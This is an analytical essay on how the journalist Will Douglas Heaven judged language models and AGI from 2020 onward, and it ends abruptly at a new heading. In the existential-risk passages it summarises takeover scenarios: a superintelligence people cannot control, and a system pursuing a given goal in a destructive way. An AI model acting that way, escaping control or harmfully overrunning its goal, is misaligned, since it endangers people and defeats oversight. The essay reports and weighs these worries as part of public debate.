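# Will Douglas Heaven on Language Models and AGI, 2020 to 2026

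## Who is Will Douglas Heaven, and what did he say about GPT-3 and AGI in 2020?

Will Douglas Heaven is a journalist and the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Since 2020 he has written there about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that would match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In July 2020 he reviewed GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention outside the research world. He published a long essay on what AI is in July 2024, and another in October 2025 that compared the belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Language models improved enormously over this period, and his articles show how one close observer judged them at each stage.

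Most of what he writes is ordinary technology reporting. The Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review has run translations of his news stories about a British immigration algorithm that the Home Office dropped after accusations of racism, a Google medical AI that did well in the laboratory but badly in hospitals, and a way to fool bots that play football. It has also run his 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and an explainer on the decades of trial and error behind ChatGPT. His argued essays are a small part of his work, but they circulate most widely. Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, an item of November 2025, welcomed the conspiracy-theory essay as a corrective to media talk that AGI is imminent.

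Most of the opinions in a news story or feature belong to the people interviewed, and the reporter's own view may take up three or four sentences. The GPT-3 review is short and fairly opinionated, so it is a good place to find Heaven's own views.

### How a language model works

A language model processes text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, given the pieces so far. To write, it picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A user steers it with a prompt, which is the opening text that the model continues.

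The model's skill comes from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network (a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic). During training, the network receives real text and predicts each next piece. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the piece that actually followed, then adjusts every parameter to make the right piece slightly more probable. The model learns whatever grammar and facts about the world it has because they help with prediction, not because anyone types them in. The argument over GPT-3 was about how much a model learns this way and whether any of it counts as understanding.

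### The GPT-3 review of July 2020

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and began giving selected outsiders access in July. MIT Technology Review published Heaven's article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* on 20 July, when social media was full of people showing off what the model had written for them.

Heaven called GPT-3 the most powerful language model ever and cited the widely reported figure of 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, released the year before, had 1.5 billion, so the count grew about 117-fold in one generation. He wrote that with language models, "size really does matter", and nothing in the article suggests that he expected the gains from size to run out.

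Heaven then describes what users had done with GPT-3. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, had used it to write short stories, songs, press releases and technical manuals. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with machine learning, gave the model a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a comic story about Londoners on Twitter. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, got it to write code for web-page layouts from plain descriptions, including one of a button that looks like a watermelon. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, said the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code gave him "a slight shiver".

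These demonstrations are impressive, but enthusiasts chose which ones to post. Heaven reports no trials of his own and doesn't say how many attempts failed for each success. The demonstrations show what GPT-3 could do on a good run but not how well it usually performed, which is a decent reason for the caution that follows. He adds that the model was still prone to sexist and racist output, a fault that further training had reduced in GPT-2.

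His central judgment is that GPT-3's human-like output and versatility came from "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". He says the model makes ridiculous mistakes that reveal "a total lack of common sense", and that even its successes lack depth and read like cut-and-paste jobs.

This argument is thin. Heaven gives no examples of howlers or cut-and-paste prose, and the longest sample in the article, a pastiche in which Jerome grumbles about Twitter, can hardly have been copied whole, since Jerome died in 1927. The contrast between engineering and smarts is also shaky, because engineering is how a thing was made, while smartness depends on what it can do. If anybody ever builds an intelligent machine, it too will be the result of excellent engineering. Heaven needs a reason to think that GPT-3 in particular lacks something, and the howlers are the only one he gives.

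Heaven concedes that what goes on inside GPT-3 isn't clear. He suggests that it "seems" to be good at synthesizing text found elsewhere on the internet, like a vast scrapbook whose snippets it glues together on demand. The image is vivid, but misleading if taken as a description of how GPT-3 works. A trained network stores parameters, not a file of snippets, although it can reproduce some passages that it has in effect memorised. And if nobody knows what the parameters are doing, the case that GPT-3 lacks genuine smarts rests entirely on its behaviour. Behaviour is respectable evidence, but a better model can overturn it.

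Heaven's forecasts were modest. He expected tools like GPT-3 to improve chatbots, help people write code, power misinformation bots and help children cheat on their homework, all of which are now everyday uses. To temper the excitement, he cited a tweet by Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 was only a very early glimpse of what AI would do. Heaven used the tweet as a warning about hype but didn't comment on its promise of much more to come.

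Heaven ended by arguing that people have a low bar for spotting intelligence, and that if something looks smart, they easily persuade themselves that it is. He then wrote, "The greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing the world it exists." This is surely a joke, borrowed from the old saying about the devil. Taken literally, it denies that any AI existed in 2020, and the joke only works if "AI" means something more than software that does clever things. In his last sentence, he called GPT-3 a huge leap forward but also a tool made by humans, with all the flaws that implies.

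### What the headline adds

The two phrases people remember from this article appear only above the body text. "Completely mindless" is in the headline, and the claim that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence" is in the standfirst, the summary line underneath. At most magazines editors write both, so Heaven may not have written either phrase.

With "mindless" the difference is small. A writer who finds no genuine smarts and a total lack of common sense can't complain much if an editor boils that down to one rude word. (It does go a step further, since lacking common sense and lacking a mind are different failings, and the second is a good deal harder to show.)

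The standfirst matters more because it contains a prediction about where this line of work leads, or fails to lead. In the body, Heaven judged GPT-3 as it stood in July 2020 and made no such prediction. He used the word "leap" twice, and he never wrote that bigger language models were a dead end. Anyone who wants to criticize or praise him for a forecast in 2020 has to rely on the standfirst, which he may not have written.

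Dismissing the standfirst as someone else's wording would be too generous to Heaven, though, because the phrase "true intelligence" appears again three months later in what reads as his own prose, where it matters to the argument.

### The harsher verdict in the same magazine

By comparison, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of AI companies, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, flatly dismissed GPT-3 in the magazine on 22 August. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) asked whether the model was an important step toward AGI and said they doubted it.

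Unlike Heaven, they gave examples of GPT-3 failing. OpenAI had not given them access despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Each prompt was the start of a story that called for everyday reasoning. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3's solution involved cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. When a prompt asked where some clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 wrote that there were a lot of clothes.

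When Marcus and Davis recast the juice story as a multiple-choice question about which mixtures are dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". An optimist might object that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and the first wording failed to bring it out. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, so nobody can trust the output. This is a strong argument that GPT-3 is unreliable but a weaker one that it lacks understanding, since people also fail a question in one form and pass it in another, and nobody takes this as proof that they don't know what the words mean. Marcus and Davis nevertheless claimed that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and never infers anything about the world.

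Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They conceded that the sample was small, and they picked the cases themselves. They also wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit, but it was the number of parameters that had grown a hundredfold. The training text had grown closer to tenfold, from about 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to the 450 they cite for GPT-3.

Like Marcus and Davis, Heaven described the model as cutting and pasting text. But he was less confident than they were about what goes on inside it, and he said nothing against its prospects. The standfirst over his July article summarizes their piece better than his own.

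### The AGI feature of October 2020

In October, Heaven wrote a feature on whether AGI is close and whether it even makes sense to try to build it. The term already had a contested history. As Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, it caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had grown too narrow and wanted a name for its original ambition. Programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, excelled at one task but could do nothing else.

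By 2020, work on AGI was funded, but people did not agree on what the term meant. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, Hao (2020), then Heaven's colleague at the magazine, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them bet on it arriving within 15 years. According to Fortune (2020), Yann LeCun had set up Facebook's research laboratory with the explicit goal of human-like intelligence, but Jerome Pesenti, who by then ran the company's AI work, hated the term AGI.

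The short definition of AGI in circulation was a machine that thinks like a person. V. "Juggy" Jagannathan, a research director at 3M, gives it in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, a blog post about a long MIT Technology Review article that is almost certainly Heaven's. He adds that views of AGI diverge widely, and he credits the term to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Jagannathan's own verdict on whether AGI is near is "not even close", which isn't evidence of Heaven's view. The definition is ambiguous because "thinks like a person" could mean that the machine gets the same things done or that something like human thought goes on inside it, and a machine might do the first without the second.

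In *Artificial general intelligence: Are we close, and does it even make sense to try?* (October 2020), Heaven distinguishes "one-algorithm" AI from "one-brain" AI and calls moving from the first to the second one of the biggest open challenges in the field. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a one-algorithm system. It mastered chess, shogi and Go with the same learning algorithm, but needed a separately trained network for each game. A one-brain system would hold all its skills in a single trained network. Legg compares such a general-purpose AI to a multi-tool.

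Heaven adds that even a one-brain system would "still not be a true intelligence", just more versatile than the programs of the day. He writes that researchers agree, whether or not they are aiming for AGI, that those programs need to become more general-purpose, and that for those who are, general-purpose AI is a necessary first step. So part of his answer to the title's second question is that the argument over AGI matters less to daily research than it seems, because believers and doubters want the same next step.

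This is hard to reconcile with the July standfirst. GPT-3 used one set of parameters to produce songs, press releases, guitar tabs and web pages. For text, that already looks like a partial one-brain system. If generality is a necessary first step toward AGI, then a more general model is some progress toward it, and the claim that GPT-3 brings nobody closer to "true intelligence" holds only if true intelligence is something further that generality doesn't supply. Heaven evidently thought it was, but he doesn't say in the passage what it is or how anyone would test for it. That makes his view hard to refute, since a machine could come to do almost everything and still fall short of a standard he hasn't stated.

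### Four questions that can come apart

A writer's view of AI involves at least four questions, and the writer can change their mind on one without changing it on the others. People often describe writers as "for" or "against" AI, which treats these questions as one.

1. How capable are LLMs? This is about what they can do and how reliably. In July 2020 Heaven's answer was a great deal, with embarrassing lapses.
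2. Do they think or understand? He said no, and his main evidence was the lapses. If later models stop making them, his answer to the first question has to change. His answer to this one could survive, but it would need new support.
3. Is AGI a clear and reachable goal? Someone can think the models superb and still find the goal too vague to reach or to miss. Someone else may find the goal perfectly clear and the models useless for reaching it, which is roughly where Marcus and Davis stood.
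4. Could AI kill everyone? Researchers call this existential risk, a term that also covers permanent ruin short of extinction. It doesn't depend on the second question at all, because a machine with no inner life could still be lethal. Heaven's GPT-3 review has nothing on it. The dangers he named there were bigotry, misinformation and homework.

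## How did he write about language models from 2021 to 2024?

In February 2021 MIT Technology Review put GPT-3 on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The editors wrote the entry and pointed readers to an article by Heaven, *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now*, which they described as showing a sample of the model's writing and explaining why some people had mixed feelings about it. They wrote that GPT-3 "doesn't understand what it's writing", which was also Heaven's answer to the second question, but they called models like it "a big step toward AI that can better understand and interact with the world". According to the standfirst over Heaven's review seven months earlier, GPT-3 wouldn't bring anyone closer to true intelligence. Treating the magazine's summary lines as Heaven's opinions would mean attributing both views to him.

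After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, Heaven wrote less about what particular models could do and more about how people interpreted them.

### The fear of extinction

Heaven's two big interviews of 2023 were with people who took the dangers of AI seriously. In May he spoke to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had become scared of the technology he helped create, partly because GPT-4 seemed able to string thoughts together. In October he spoke to Ilya Sutskever, who had set up a team at OpenAI to work out how to keep a superintelligence under control. Heaven returned to the Sutskever interview in his 2025 essay. Both interviews are relevant to the second, third and fourth questions, but they give Hinton's and Sutskever's views rather than Heaven's.

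His own view of the fear is clearer in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (June 2023). The Center for AI Safety, which Heaven calls "agenda-pushing", had just published a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Sam Altman and hundreds of others signed it.

Heaven presents the basic argument that the philosopher Karina Vold, one of the signatories, made in 2017. It is possible that people will build a machine that outsmarts them, possible that they won't be able to control it, and possible that it will do things they don't want. So it is possible that they will build something that wipes them out and be unable to stop it. Heaven objects that such scenarios rest on "a string of what-ifs". He's right that the argument establishes very little, since three things can each be possible without being possible together,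 and it doesn't give the odds. But any argument about an unprecedented event will be a string of what-ifs. The useful next step is to ask how likely each one is, and Heaven instead asks why so many people have come to believe the conclusion.

Most of the explanations come from interviewees. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, compares the belief to religious fervor. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society suspects that the threat of regulation pushed people to take a position, and François Chollet, then at Google, points out that the top companies need the public to think AGI is coming. Heaven himself writes that there is "reason to be cynical", that inflated fears are good for business, and that less extreme harms may get overlooked. A commercial motive wouldn't show that the fears are wrong, and it explains Altman's signature much better than those of university researchers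 such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Heaven concedes in the article that superintelligence isn't necessary for a disaster, and that "dumb machines, given too much leeway", could cause one too. The point matters for the rest of his work, and it means he can't dismiss the fourth question by answering no to the second. He also reports that Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said he was now keeping an open mind but still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

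### What a test score means

On 30 August 2023 Heaven published an article about the first question and how to answer it. The magazine has run it under two headlines, *AI hype is built on high test scores. Those tests are flawed* and *Large language models aren’t people. Let’s stop testing them as if they were*. OpenAI had published a long list of exams that GPT-4 had passed, including the bar exam, and Heaven thought such results were feeding "a hype machine".

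Bar examiners ask a would-be lawyer a few hundred questions and infer a great deal that they never tested. This works fairly well for people because somebody who can answer the questions has usually learned the law and can apply it to a slightly different case. Nobody has shown that these abilities go together in a language model. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), a good bar exam score doesn't show that a model can counsel a nervous client.

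A model's training data may also have included the answers to a test. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for coding competitions. It solved all ten from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten from afterwards. OpenAI said it had checked its exams for overlap with the training data, but Heaven notes that such checks can miss similar but not identical questions.

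Taylor Webb, a psychologist at UCLA, avoided this problem by writing new puzzles. He took the rules behind Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, and replaced the shapes with numbers. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with people on these and other analogy problems. GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some of them. (The paper appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, not in Nature as Heaven writes.) Melanie Mitchell admired the study but objected that using numbers made the task easier by removing the visual part. GPT-4 did worse than people on her own puzzles.

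Even when a model hasn't memorized the answer, a small change to the question can make it fail. Michal Kosinski of Stanford told GPT-3 about a woman named Sam who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate, and Kosinski took this as a sign that it could track what other people believe. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, then changed the story so that the bag was transparent or Sam couldn't read, and GPT-3 got her beliefs wrong. GPT-3 had done well on Webb's tests, but it also failed a children's puzzle about moving gumballs from one bowl to another.

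These are good reasons to distrust a headline score, but some may not last. Memorized answers and fragile performance are faults in particular models and tests, and later ones may not have them. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions the gold medals that AI systems have since won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. The more basic objection, that human tests rest on assumptions about human minds, still applies as scores rise. *Position: Stop evaluating AI with human tests*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls it an "ontological error" to read such scores as evidence of human-like traits. Dropping human exams wouldn't fix everything, though. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute examined 445 benchmarks, many of them built for AI, and found that popular ones are often unreliable, according to Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities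 May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*.

Heaven doesn't mention that if passing a test made for people doesn't show that a model understands, as the basic objection holds, then failing one doesn't show that it lacks understanding. The gumball puzzle is a test made for people. The mistakes on which he based his 2020 verdict were, informally, failures of such tests too, since they count as evidence of missing common sense mainly because a person who made them would lack it. If the August 2023 argument is right, "not genuine smarts" has less support than it had before.

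He now asks the second question instead of answering it. A high score might be evidence of understanding, "a mindless statistical trick", or rote repetition. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, suggests borrowing from animal research, where experimenters studying how a rat finds its way through a maze rule out one explanation after another. Ullman says he would be easier to convince if someone could find out what the models had learned.

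### Is "nobody knows exactly why" a retreat?

In *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, published on 4 March 2024, Heaven explained that it was proving difficult to find out why language models could do what they did. He started with an accident at OpenAI. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards were trying to teach a language model to add, but it memorized the sums they showed it and failed on new ones. They left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and when they came back, the model could add. They called this sudden late success grokking.

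The size of models is also a puzzle. A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples perfectly, like a wiggly line that goes through every dot on a chart, and then do badly on anything new. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it led them to expect that as models grew, their errors on new data would fall and then rise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that in some models the errors fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Alicia Curth and colleagues at Cambridge disagreed, arguing that the pattern is an illusion caused by using the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity.

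In *Letter to Editor* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained about Heaven's August 2023 article and asked at what point people should start worrying about AI. The reader later added that his March 2024 article was "a positive evolution". Heaven's admissions of ignorance had changed little, however. He wrote in 2020 that what goes on inside GPT-3 "isn't clear", and in August 2023 that nobody knows exactly how these models work. By March 2024 he had made that admission the subject of an article.

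He did change his description of what the models do. In 2020 he wrote that GPT-3 seemed like a scrapbook of snippets glued together. In 2024 he wrote that models "do not just memorize patterns they have seen but come up with rules", and that large language models have "an astonishing ability to generalize". This is a substantial correction, since a scrapbook can't do either, but he doesn't point it out. He had, however, hedged the scrapbook image with "seems", and by 2024 he was writing about better models.

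Half of Heaven's original case was that GPT-3's successes were shallow and cut-and-paste, and he no longer describes the models that way. His conclusion, "not genuine smarts," could still be true, because a machine might generalize in ways that nobody can explain and still lack whatever he means by smarts.

The phrase "nobody knows why" covers two questions. The first, which most of the March article is about, is why training produces general rules at all. The second is what procedure a trained model follows when it answers a question, and this matters more for whether the model understands. Researchers have made some progress on the second question. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), they have identified procedures that models use for simple arithmetic and for retrieving earlier words in a sentence, and have found that a model sometimes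 uses different procedures for variations of the same task. That might partly explain why a transparent popcorn bag could cause so much trouble.

### "What is AI?"

Heaven covered the whole dispute in *What is AI?* (10 July 2024), a long first-person essay that touches on all four questions but mostly concerns the second and third. His short answer, given near the start, is that AI is a catchall term for technologies that make computers do things that seem to need intelligence when people do them. He then says that he can't really tell readers what AI is, and that the people building it don't really know either. He presents the rival camps, traces the argument back to the 1950s, discusses science fiction and ideology, and ends with his own opinion.

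The main believer in his account is Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, who had failed to get earlier models to do middle-school mathematics. GPT-4 managed it at once. Bubeck and his colleagues then gave it tasks they thought were new, such as proving in verse that there are infinitely many primes, or adding a horn to a unicorn drawn in computer code. They concluded that it showed "sparks" of AGI. Heaven reports the objections fairly fully. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. The unicorn task may also not have been new, since there were online forums about drawing animals in the same code. Another group got the public version to draw a passable unicorn in a different programming language, but couldn't get it to rotate the drawing by 90 degrees.

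Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, takes the other side. She and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but never its meaning. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts answering one of the islanders. Its replies are convincing until she asks it to build a coconut catapult, or calls for help because a bear is attacking her. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

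The example is persuasive partly because the octopus has seen so little text. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about catapults and bears, and may well give sensible advice about both. If Bender and Koller reply that more text is only more form, then no answer from a model could count against them, and the dispute is about how to define "meaning" rather than what models can do.

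Gary Marcus, a different kind of critic, thinks neural networks alone won't produce AGI, but he expects it to arrive this century after "a breakthrough or two or four". Heaven also describes a wait-and-see camp, and his main examples are Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Olah thinks it is hard to reconcile what researchers see inside the models with the extreme version of Bender's view, but he won't claim much more than that.

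#### A name chosen for a grant application

The historical chapter supports Heaven's claim that hype has been part of AI from the start. John McCarthy came up with the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding application for a summer program at Dartmouth College. He and his coauthors thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Some of his colleagues disliked the name. Arthur Samuel thought "artificial" sounded phony, Claude Shannon preferred "automata studies", and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell kept calling their work "complex information processing" for years.

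The Dartmouth group also passed on a disagreement about whether to work out the rules of reasoning and write them into a program, or to let neural networks learn patterns for themselves. Both approaches fell out of favor in the early 1970s, after a report for the British government argued that the field had made no real progress. Heaven recalls that when he finished his PhD in computer science in 2008, only one person in his department was working on neural networks, the technology behind all of today's language models.

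The story shows that the name was chosen partly to promote the research, but it doesn't show that the goal was confused. The Dartmouth list of things machines should do was reasonably concrete, and "complex information processing" would have described the same research but promoted it less well.

#### Why the argument goes on

Heaven thinks most of these disputes arise because there is no good account of what intelligence is or how to recognize it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their behavior. If a questioner can't tell a computer's typed answers from a person's, the computer may as well be said to think. In a BBC discussion two years later, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that it wasn't enough for a machine to print a complaint about a new program; it would have to do so because it really disliked the program. The philosopher Ned Block developed the objection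 in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores an answer to every possible question and looks it up. Block wrote that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would seem intelligent.

Block's machine shows that, in principle, behavior can't settle the matter. The example is less useful for real models, because a table of every possible conversation would be impossibly large. A machine of practical size that copes with new conversations must do something cleverer than look them up, although it may look up some things. Pavlick's team found that one model used the same encoding to get from France to Paris and from Poland to Warsaw. She calls this "literally a lookup table", but the model had learned the table by itself.

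The rest of Heaven's explanation is social. The companies keep their training data secret, a lot of money is at stake, and many people in the industry grew up on science fiction. He also discusses at length the views of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the race for AGI to techno-utopian beliefs and link several of them to eugenics. He admits that few people would accept these beliefs in their extreme form. The beliefs may help explain why people want AGI, but they have no bearing on whether people can build it.

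#### Where he comes down

At the end, Heaven repeats his 2020 line about AI's greatest trick and says, "I still think that". He explains that people by nature read intelligence into certain kinds of behavior, "whether it's there or not". This is much milder than the original joke, since it leaves open that the intelligence might be there. He is skeptical of many of the industry's claims and doesn't think AI is humanlike or the solution to most problems. He calls AI "an idea, a vision, a kind of wish fulfillment". But he says he can't tell readers whether there is "magic" in the models, and he agrees with Pavlick, who doesn't like being asked for a yes-or-no answer about whether a model understands.

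So his answer to the second question had softened from "not genuine smarts" to "not humanlike", which still allows for a very intelligent machine. The phrase "completely mindless", from the 2020 headline, also appears in this essay, but in a passage where Heaven explains what Bender and Koller think.

Calling AI an idea also lets him avoid part of the first question. The description fits the term "AI", which people have applied to many technologies. But you can test whether GPT-4 can write a working program without defining AI, and he spends much less of the essay on that than on what people call it.

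### Robert Logan's reply

Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto, published an answer that autumn in the journal New Explorations. In *What is AI? An Interesting Question and a Probe*, Logan (2024) argues that AI has no intelligence of any kind. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals that one desires. He reasons that computers aren't intelligent because desires require emotions, which computers don't have. He attributes the intelligence to the people who build the machine and those who decide what to ask it. He compares AI to an encyclopedia or a writing system, which also helped people do things they couldn't do before but which nobody calls intelligent.

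Logan's conclusion follows from his definition of intelligence, but it depends entirely on that definition. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems can agree that computers have no desires and still call them intelligent. Logan doesn't keep to his definition either. He writes that a bacterium has more intelligence than an AI device because it is to some degree aware of its own existence, but he doesn't claim that bacteria have emotions. The encyclopedia comparison has the same problem as Heaven's scrapbook comparison, because an encyclopedia can't add two numbers that aren't in it.

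Logan also dismisses the idea of AI taking control as science fiction, arguing that a machine without desires has nothing it wants to achieve. This rules out a machine that resents its owners, but not the danger that worried Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, when Heaven interviewed him in 2023. Hendrycks was worried that people could give a system a goal and that the system, because it was broken, would pursue the goal in an alien and destructive way.

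## Why did he compare AGI to a conspiracy theory in 2025, and does the comparison hold?

Heaven had called AI a kind of wish fulfillment in *What is AI?* He made a harsher case against AGI in particular in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published on 30 October 2025 as part of an MIT Technology Review series on conspiracy theories. Most of the essay concerns the third question, whether AGI is a clear and reachable goal. Heaven writes that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory". He considers it consequential because it props up the profits of some very valuable companies and justifies huge spending on data centers and power plants.

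Before developing the comparison, Heaven writes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and admits that the analogy isn't perfect. He also says he doesn't want to dismiss the field's "very real, often jaw-dropping results", including those of people who believe in AGI. So the essay doesn't depend on language models being weak, and listing their achievements doesn't address his argument.

Heaven's qualification weakens as the essay goes on. Halfway through, he writes that AGI has taken hold "like all the most powerful conspiracies". He also switches between two different accusations: "conspiracy", meaning a secret plot, and "conspiracy theory", meaning a belief, usually a false one, that such a plot exists.

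### How the idea spread

Heaven begins his history in 2007 with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose failed startup, Webmind, had tried to train a digital baby brain on the early internet. Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines that could do many of the things people do. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. At the time, most serious researchers thought the idea of building such machines was a bit of a joke.

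Goertzel told Heaven that three things changed this. An annual AGI conference, which he helped set up in 2008, kept attracting new students. Legg took the term to DeepMind, and having a company behind it made it look more legitimate. Some early believers also knew powerful people. Goertzel had worked at investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund, and recalls spending a day trying to "drum AGI into his head".

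Thiel was also hearing from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI will almost certainly be a catastrophe. In 2000 Yudkowsky cofounded a research institute that soon focused on preventing one, and Thiel was an early donor. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. Thiel and Elon Musk later helped set up OpenAI. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which put Yudkowsky's worries in a form that people like Musk and Bill Gates would read. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

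This is the most interesting part of the essay, because it shows that people who feared AGI helped start the race to build it. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, adds that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to "maybe stop". Nobody had a valuable AGI company to promote then, so commercial interest doesn't explain where the fear came from, though it may explain why executives talk about extinction now.

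Heaven presents this history as the typical path of a conspiracy theory, which starts on the fringes and ends up influencing people in power. But plenty of correct ideas have taken the same path, including neural networks, which were deeply unfashionable when Heaven was a student.

Heaven also reuses a 2020 interview in which Legg told him that talk of AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe", but that the idea was now "coming in from the cold". Heaven used this in 2020 to show an unfashionable research goal becoming respectable, and in 2025 he uses it to show a fringe belief going mainstream. The quotation fits both descriptions, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Legg had also said that he had no very clear definition when he suggested the name, because he was thinking of a field of study rather than a thing to build. Heaven treats this as hand-waving. But fields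 often have vague names, and in the 2020 feature Legg also described general-purpose AI more concretely, as a multi-tool, which Heaven leaves out in 2025.

### The three marks

Heaven lists three ingredients of a conspiracy theory and says AGI has just about all of them. The first is a scheme flexible enough to sustain belief when things don't go to plan. The second is a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths. The third is hope of salvation from the horrors of this world.

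On flexibility, he asks which humans a machine has to match under the usual definition of AGI, on what kind of task, and across how wide a range. These are fair questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, reviewed the existing definitions in 2023 and found that some required a machine to learn, some to make money, and some to have a body. Heaven doesn't mention that the same researchers proposed an answer, a scale that ranks systems by the breadth of their abilities and the percentage of skilled adults they outperform. People can disagree about where on that scale AGI begins, but a forecast that names a level can be proved wrong.

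Heaven also emphasizes a remark by Goertzel, who doesn't think language models contain sparks of AGI and is surprised that some experts think they could reach human level. "On the other hand, you can't prove it's not true," Goertzel added. Heaven repeats the line as a sign of conspiracy thinking, but in context Goertzel is conceding that language models might reach human level, though he doubts it. Goertzel does believe in AGI (the debate outline in Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* gives his date as 2029), but he wasn't using the remark to defend that belief.

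The evidence for hidden truths is weaker. Heaven says researchers who take AGI for granted seem to know something he doesn't, but that none of them has been able to tell him what it is. His main example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Heaven tells readers they don't need to read it to get the idea, and says believers don't need "cold, hard facts" as long as they feel the truth. This is unfair, because Aschenbrenner's first chapter extrapolates from the growth of computing power and from improvements in algorithms. The extrapolation may be a bad one, but he published it for anyone to check, and readers need to read it to do so.

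The hope of salvation is easy to document. Altman promises abundance, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind talks about colonizing the galaxy. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, says AGI gives hope to people who think other routes to a better life have run out. But this part of the comparison fits the optimists much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who expects the machines to kill everyone and wants a worldwide ban on building them.

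Heaven waits until the end to discuss the most familiar feature of conspiracy theories, a powerful group secretly controlling events. He concedes that AGI believers don't accuse anyone of this, then asks whether that group might be the Silicon Valley leaders who have pushed the idea hardest, since they profit from it most. He is partly joking, but he comes close to proposing a conspiracy theory of his own. It is plausible that companies simply exaggerate when it is profitable, which requires no secret coordination. The people in his history don't act like a coordinated group either. Thiel reportedly warned Altman in 2023 about Yudkowsky's influence at OpenAI, and Thiel has since named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist, according to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*.

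Without the secret plot, the remaining features fit a religion at least as well as a conspiracy theory. Heaven's interviewees mostly seem to agree. Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, compares AGI to the New Age movement, and the sociologist Kelly Joyce calls the belief in technology "a religion". Meredith Whittaker had made much the same comparison when she spoke to Heaven in 2023.

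### Who is relying on faith?

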